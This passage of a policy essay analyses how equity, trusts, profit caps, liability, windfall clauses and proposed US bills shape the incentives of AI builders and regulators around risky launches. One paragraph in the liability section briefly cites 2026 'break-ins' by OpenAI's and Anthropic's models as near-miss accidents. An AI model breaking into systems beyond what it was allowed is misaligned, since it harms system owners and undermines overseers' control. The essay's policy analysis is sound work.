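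The trustees also mostly have to work through the directors they choose. The filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Even the board may not see every important decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), hadn't found any explicit rule that a powerful and possibly dangerous model must go to the board before release.

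Mowshowitz interprets the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote through a third special share class, Class E, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The power to overrule applies only to limited matters, so they can't reverse every decision they dislike. It could be a useful safeguard if the trustees became reckless or someone captured the trust, but it belongs to two groups with a great deal of equity, whose interests the trust is supposed to balance. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that an employee who joins a rival loses her Class E stock, so some of the people who know the company best have no vote.

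Trustees without shares may also lack the knowledge to judge a model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Frazier calls its design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped to choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Gad Weiss compares an autonomous weapon with an app that picks music. Anyone can see that losing control of the weapon would be catastrophic, but it takes technical skill to judge how likely that is. The app is easy to understand, but its effects on culture are harder to grasp. Weiss therefore argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that a founder with a conflict of interest may protect the public better than an impartial outsider when the danger is highly technical. He adds that outsiders can trust a founder who advises against a profitable product, because that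 advice goes against the founder's own interest. They have much less reason to trust a founder who calls the product safe, which is the advice they will usually get.

Directors with nothing to lose can also be careless with other people's money. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, couldn't easily remove. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings in a dispute over the brand. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was "ill-considered". That is a fair complaint on behalf of Unilever's shareholders, but at a company that could cause a catastrophe, part of the point of an independent board is its willingness to lose shareholders' money.

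Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers are broader than those of Anthropic's trust. But the foundation has a financial interest in the business, because it owns 26% of it and would have less to give away if OpenAI's value fell. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, said that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

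OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI therefore already has a chief executive who reportedly owns no direct equity making that decision, and the committee can stop him.

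Legal power may not be enough when everyone else has equity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, calls staff and business partners with large claims on future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from shareholders but not from these groups, which can withhold labour or computing power. Its main example is the staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023. An independent review later found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show whether staff would resist a halt for safety reasons. It does suggest that the committee should explain to employees in advance what would trigger a halt.

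Weiss points out that even a trustee who cares only about the public may back down if the alternative is that the company collapses and less careful rivals take its place. That reasoning could be correct, but trustees could also use it to excuse any release.

Anthropic's arrangements will change as its founders leave. Once the Class F share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company then. The trust was meant to put people without shares in charge. For now, its control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, so Daniela Amodei, one of the largest individual shareholders, has been able to sit on that committee and help choose candidates for the board.

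### Giving the money away

The Anthropic co-founders could fulfill their non-binding pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity without losing control of the company. Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share lets each founder keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their stock. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities. The pledge would therefore reduce the founders' financial stake but barely change their influence, which may matter more to them.

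Giving away a fixed percentage does little to reduce a founder's financial incentive. Under logarithmic utility, a founder whose fortune would double from $14 billion to $28 billion has a threshold of 4.3%, counting only his private gain. If he gives away 80%, what he keeps still doubles, from $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion, and his threshold rises slightly, to 4.7%, because he has a little less to lose. A binding promise to give away everything above a fixed sum, such as $1 billion, would work better, because his own wealth would be the same whether or not the company's value doubled.

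A donor who cares about the gift still wants the share price to rise. Suppose the founder's 80% would grow from $11.2 billion to $22.4 billion, and charities could save a life for every $5,000. The extra money would save about 2.2 million people, or 0.03% of the world's population. If he values all lives equally, he should accept at most 0.03% additional risk of extinction for the sake of that gift, compared with 4.3% for a founder who wants the money for himself. He might accept more if he thinks his company's success will do far more good than his donations.

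Matching staff donations of equity makes giving more attractive, but it also gives donors more reason to worry about the share price. According to an Anthropic employee who has made a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that early employees donate, up to half of their equity, and matches later employees one for one on up to a quarter. If the match is in shares, an early employee who pledges $1 million of stock would direct $4 million in total, and a 10% fall in the price would cost her chosen causes $400,000. The same employee argued that their own pledge hardly changed their incentives, because colleagues with much larger holdings would support similar causes anyway. If so, refusing equity would hardly change the employee's incentives either.

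Charities that keep donated shares gain a financial interest in the company. An AI safety group that depends on Anthropic stock could find it harder to call for a pause in AI development. Selling the shares quickly would reduce that problem, though the group might still hope for another donation.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, shows that someone with a large holding can still voice concerns about AI. He expected to make billions from Anthropic's listing, but he has worried publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He says he and his wife invested "to promote safety". He was already a billionaire and didn't need the money, so he is a poor guide to how an ordinary employee would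 behave.

### Capping the profit

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of investors and employees and promised any excess to its nonprofit parent. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return as much as $1 billion. OpenAI abandoned the caps when it restructured in 2025.

A cap that high has no effect until a company is enormously successful, and even a low one is easy to get around, as Weiss explains. Many investors in AI start-ups are technology companies that want early access to the systems or a customer for their computing power. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of such strategic goals. Individuals can also profit indirectly. OpenAI reportedly did business,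 or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had invested, and a cap on OpenAI's shares wouldn't limit what he earned from those companies.

A cap on an owner's payout can also turn her against spending on safety. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or cut it to $90 million, because of its cost. The feature adds $5 million on average, so an owner without a cap gains an average of $2.5 million. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls. She loses $2.5 million on average, so she has a reason to veto the feature.

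The same cap would make her oppose reckless launches, which Weiss's example leaves out. The table's last column adds a hasty launch that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $150 million or cut it to $50 million.

| Cap on one owner's payout | Average gain or loss from the safety feature | Average gain or loss from the hasty launch |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | None |
| $50 million | Loses $2.5 million | Loses $12.5 million |
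| No cap | Gains $2.5 million | None |

A cap close to what the owner already expects to receive makes her dislike every gamble. That helps the public only if the launch is a bigger gamble than the safety work. A very low cap leaves her indifferent to both, so even a mild concern for other people could determine which she chooses.

Weiss also worries that unusual structures will scare off the investors and staff that responsible companies need. Anthropic's listing is strong evidence that a successful company can overcome this. Anthropic told buyers of ordinary shares in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, and they still bought a record amount. Those buyers gave up control, but their potential profit was not capped. OpenAI's experience suggests that investors find a cap on profit much harder to accept.

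### The hope of a longer life

None of these remedies, including giving up shares, removes a builder's hope that AI will extend her life. The trustees who supervise her are also aging and may have the same hope.

Moving decisions to people without shares could give more influence to the wish to see AI launched within one's own lifetime, because trustees and directors tend to be older than engineers. An American man of 72 has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying within a year. In Bostrom's model, a risk that high can leave him almost no personal reason to wait for a safer launch, while a healthy chief executive of 41 would want to wait for years. Choosing trustees of different ages would balance their personal preferences about timing but wouldn't remove them.

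## Liability, shared gains and outside decision-makers

A company can reverse its own reforms, as OpenAI did when it dropped its profit caps, but governments can impose rules that are harder to undo. Such rules could leave builders' shares alone and instead make the company pay for the harm it causes, spread the gains more widely, or give someone outside the company the final say over a launch.

### Liability that falls on one player

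In Tan's model of a race between two states, a disaster costs each of them D whichever one caused it, so D drops out of the choice between leading and following. To restore the deterrent, Tan proposes a private liability, L, that falls only on the player who deploys. If deployment costs I and the system is worth V and has a probability π of being safe, a player in a winner-takes-all race now deploys only when

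V > (I + (1 − π)L) / π

L stays in the calculation because the follower doesn't pay it. A disaster costs the two players 2D between them, so deployment is worthwhile for the pair only when

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The two conditions are the same if L equals 2D. Each player then waits until deployment is worthwhile for both of them together, which eliminates what Tan calls the suicide region.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player 200. Without liability, the players deploy once the system is worth 12.5. With a liability of 400, which covers the full damage, they wait until it is worth 112.5. A liability of 200 covers only half the damage and would raise the threshold to 62.5.

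Liability normally has to cover only the harm to other people, because fear of being hurt already makes people careful about their own safety. In Tan's race that fear has no effect, so liability must also cover the player's own losses. By the same reasoning, liability for a disaster that would hurt eight billion people must cover what all of them would lose.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay that much for causing the end of the world, but a smaller liability still helps. In the example, a liability of 70 is enough to stop a player from deploying a system worth 30, which it would otherwise do at an expected loss of 26. Tan would also make the developer put the money in escrow before deploying, which partly answers Shavell's problem of companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for.

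Escrow doesn't help if no court survives to award the money. Tan proposes that the developer forfeit the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan's formula doesn't reflect this, because it applies the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in the example. A guaranteed loss of 80 would deter a player as much as a 20% chance of losing 400.

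A penalty of this kind can deter someone from risking extinction because she pays it even if the launch succeeds, which reduces her gain. But a company that gets its certificate keeps its money, so the scheme is only as reliable as the certifier. Tan adds that a player who expects total dominance might be willing to forfeit the money.

### Near misses, insurance and personal liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different answer to the missing courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts charge developers for the disaster that could have happened when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In simplified form,

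punitive damages = expected harm nobody could collect / chance of a near miss

Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, far more than the developer could ever pay. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident first, the court would add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. Before launch, the developer would then face an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected harm, even though nobody could sue after the disaster.

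The sums quickly become too large to collect. If the disaster were extinction and the court valued each life at only $1 million, the punitive damages would be $800 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary compensation, and courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Judges or legislators would need to relax both limits for Weil's proposal to work.

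The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are the kind of accident he has in mind. A court would have to decide whether they were a step towards something much worse or, as Anthropic first told Congress, the result of a badly configured test. With billions of dollars at stake, a developer would have strong reason to argue for the innocent explanation and some reason to hide the next incident.

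Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which turns the risk of a future lawsuit into a premium due now. To cover a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, an insurer would charge at least $100 million, and tests that halved the risk would save the company about $50 million. An employee who plans to sell her shares in February can ignore a lawsuit that might come in the summer, but a large premium would reduce profits while she still owns the shares. The insurer would need to be able to check how careful the company was, or a reckless developer would pay the same as a cautious one. Premiums would also leave out the risk of extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay that claim.

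Making executives personally liable would remove the protection that limited liability gives their savings. But a fixed penalty would deter the richest executives least. A fine of $100 million is less than 0.4% of Dario Amodei's fortune on paper, but it would ruin most safety managers. A penalty proportional to wealth, or a prison sentence, would be harder for a billionaire to ignore, as long as the law also stopped companies from reimbursing fines. Cautious people may still refuse a job in which one mistake could bankrupt or imprison them, and leave it to someone who worries less.

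American legislators have recently returned to liability. After the fight over SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, state bills put less weight on liability and more on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In October 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such laws are hard to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed one proposed oversight framework and concluded that its other duties depend on liability for severe harms to have consequences, but the framework stated that liability only as a principle.

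### Sharing the gains

A player also has less reason to rush if coming second is less painful. In Tan's model, the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them if the follower's share of the prize, S, is at least

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the numbers above, that is 40/90, or 44%. If the disaster were twice as costly, the share would have to be 47%.

Tan suggests sharing the gains through a windfall clause, an idea O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Before a company knows whether it will succeed, it promises to give away part of any profits above some extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion a year). The promise costs the company very little when it signs, since it will probably never have to pay.

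However, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to benefit humanity in general, while Tan's condition requires it to go to the rival. In the model, the players wait until the system is worth 112.5 if the winner gives 44% of the prize to its rival, but only until it is worth 22.5 if that share goes to the public. A gift to the public makes winning less valuable but leaves the loser with nothing, so it would have to be 89% of the prize to produce the same delay.

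Sharing a company's profits with the public also changes what its staff stand to gain, since their shares are a claim on those profits. In the simple model of an insider's choice, success gave everyone a gain of 0.25 and the insider another 0.75 from his shares. If a windfall clause halves his private gain and raises the public one to 0.35, the highest risk he would accept falls from 50% to 42%, while the outsider's rises from 20% to 26%. The gap between them shrinks by almost half, partly because the outsider now accepts more risk.

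A real windfall clause would probably do much less. An employee who wants to sell shares next year has little reason to care about profits above $1 trillion, and a founder who wants a place in history would get it with or without the clause. The clause would also be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because the company would then be richer than most countries.

Tan would combine prize-sharing with inspections. A player who can see that its rival is years from deploying knows it has time to slow down and work on safety. But inspections could cause a panic near the end of the race, when a player who learns that its rival is nearly ready might launch an unsafe system first. Giving the loser a share of the prize makes that panic less likely.

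### Who would approve a launch

Liability and profit-sharing still leave the launch decision to builders. A government could require companies to get approval before each release, but that comes too late for dangers that appear while a company is testing a model or using it internally. With a licence, the government can set conditions on how a company develops its systems and withdraw the licence, though officials may know only what the company reports. Evaluators who work inside the company can see a model before its staff start relying on it.

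By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
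| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
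| Status | Revision of a bill from July 2026 | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would apply when early access gives builders the most reason to hurry.

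The act's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to match its Mythos models within a year.

None of the three is law or likely to become law soon. In September, President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

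The White House has meanwhile moved towards more control. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to Hashim and colleagues, by December the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect have formalised what the administration was already doing. The SI Force, a White House body, had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

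### Who would have a stake in the regulator

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with an exception for small shareholdings. An Anthropic employee who joined CAISI would have to sell her shares or stay out of decisions about the company. She would also forfeit any stock that hadn't vested, so the people who know most about the models have a strong financial reason not to become regulators.

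Officials who hope to join a company later are harder to deal with. Suppose a government evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could get a job at OpenAI, where stock pay averaged $1.5 million in 2025. If a lenient report would raise her chance of working there for two years by ten percentage points, leniency is worth about $300,000 to her, more than a year's salary. This hope works like unvested equity, but no disclosure form records it. A company might instead prefer to hire evaluators known for finding problems, which would reward her for being tough. A ban on joining AI companies for several years would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the best candidates.

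Evaluators embedded in a company would also make friends there, which could sway their judgment even if they owned no shares. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this influence and let them compare safety practices.

Private verifiers have a different stake because they need customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement in Capitol Releases. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, verifiers may find it easiest to win business by passing more models. The Institute for Security and Technology says government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

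Even a regulator with no financial interests answers to politicians. Under the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A president might want a model released quickly to stay ahead of China, or blocked to punish a company that had criticised him.

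### Freedom to warn

Outside decision-makers depend on insiders to tell them what is happening. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for warning the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

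SB 53 leaves out many of the people who might want to speak. Jacob Coxon trained new models at Anthropic and probably wouldn't have counted as risk staff. The law also doesn't cover warnings to journalists or the public, so it wouldn't have protected what he and Daniel Kokotajlo did. An agreement like OpenAI's old exit contracts couldn't lawfully stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general, but SB 53 alone wouldn't free her to criticise the company in a newspaper. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California is still working out how to apply the law, and that its choices will affect AI rules elsewhere.

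The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more people. It would protect employees and contractors in any role who warn regulators, Congress or their own managers about a serious danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Someone fired for such a warning could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Like SB 53, it would not specifically protect warnings to the press.

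Congress had not passed the bill by June 2026, when the draft Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarised the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, and mentioned audits and incident reports but not whistleblower protections. For now, a worried engineer outside California relies mainly on general employment law, which often protects people who report illegal conduct but not those who report dangers that no law forbids.

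### The case against strong outside control

Officials know less about the models than the people who build them do. Schiff wrote in September that he was "far from an expert" despite four years of learning about AI (Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Requiring approval also achieves little if the agency can't keep up with new models. It might approve them without proper review, or delay safe ones while it looks for staff. Embedded evaluators would learn faster than officials who read reports, but the government would still have to compete with the companies to recruit them.

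Delay could also lead to deaths if AI improves medicine. By the same reasoning as for a year's delay, a 30-day review would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, even if AI could have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Ten such reviews, each holding up all progress, would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.6 points in total, which is modest if the risk is 10% but impossible if it is only 0.5% to begin with. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public will blame them if a system they approved causes a disaster, but rarely for deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented.

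The most serious objection is that companies could capture the regulator or write its rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once called for the government to license powerful models. Licences can protect established companies from new competitors. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

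Anthropic's draft bill would apply only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk at about the same level. The draft would also make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model, so a company would need to win over only that department.

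Keeping state laws in force gives some protection against regulatory capture. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so a developer that captured the federal regulator would still be subject to California's laws.
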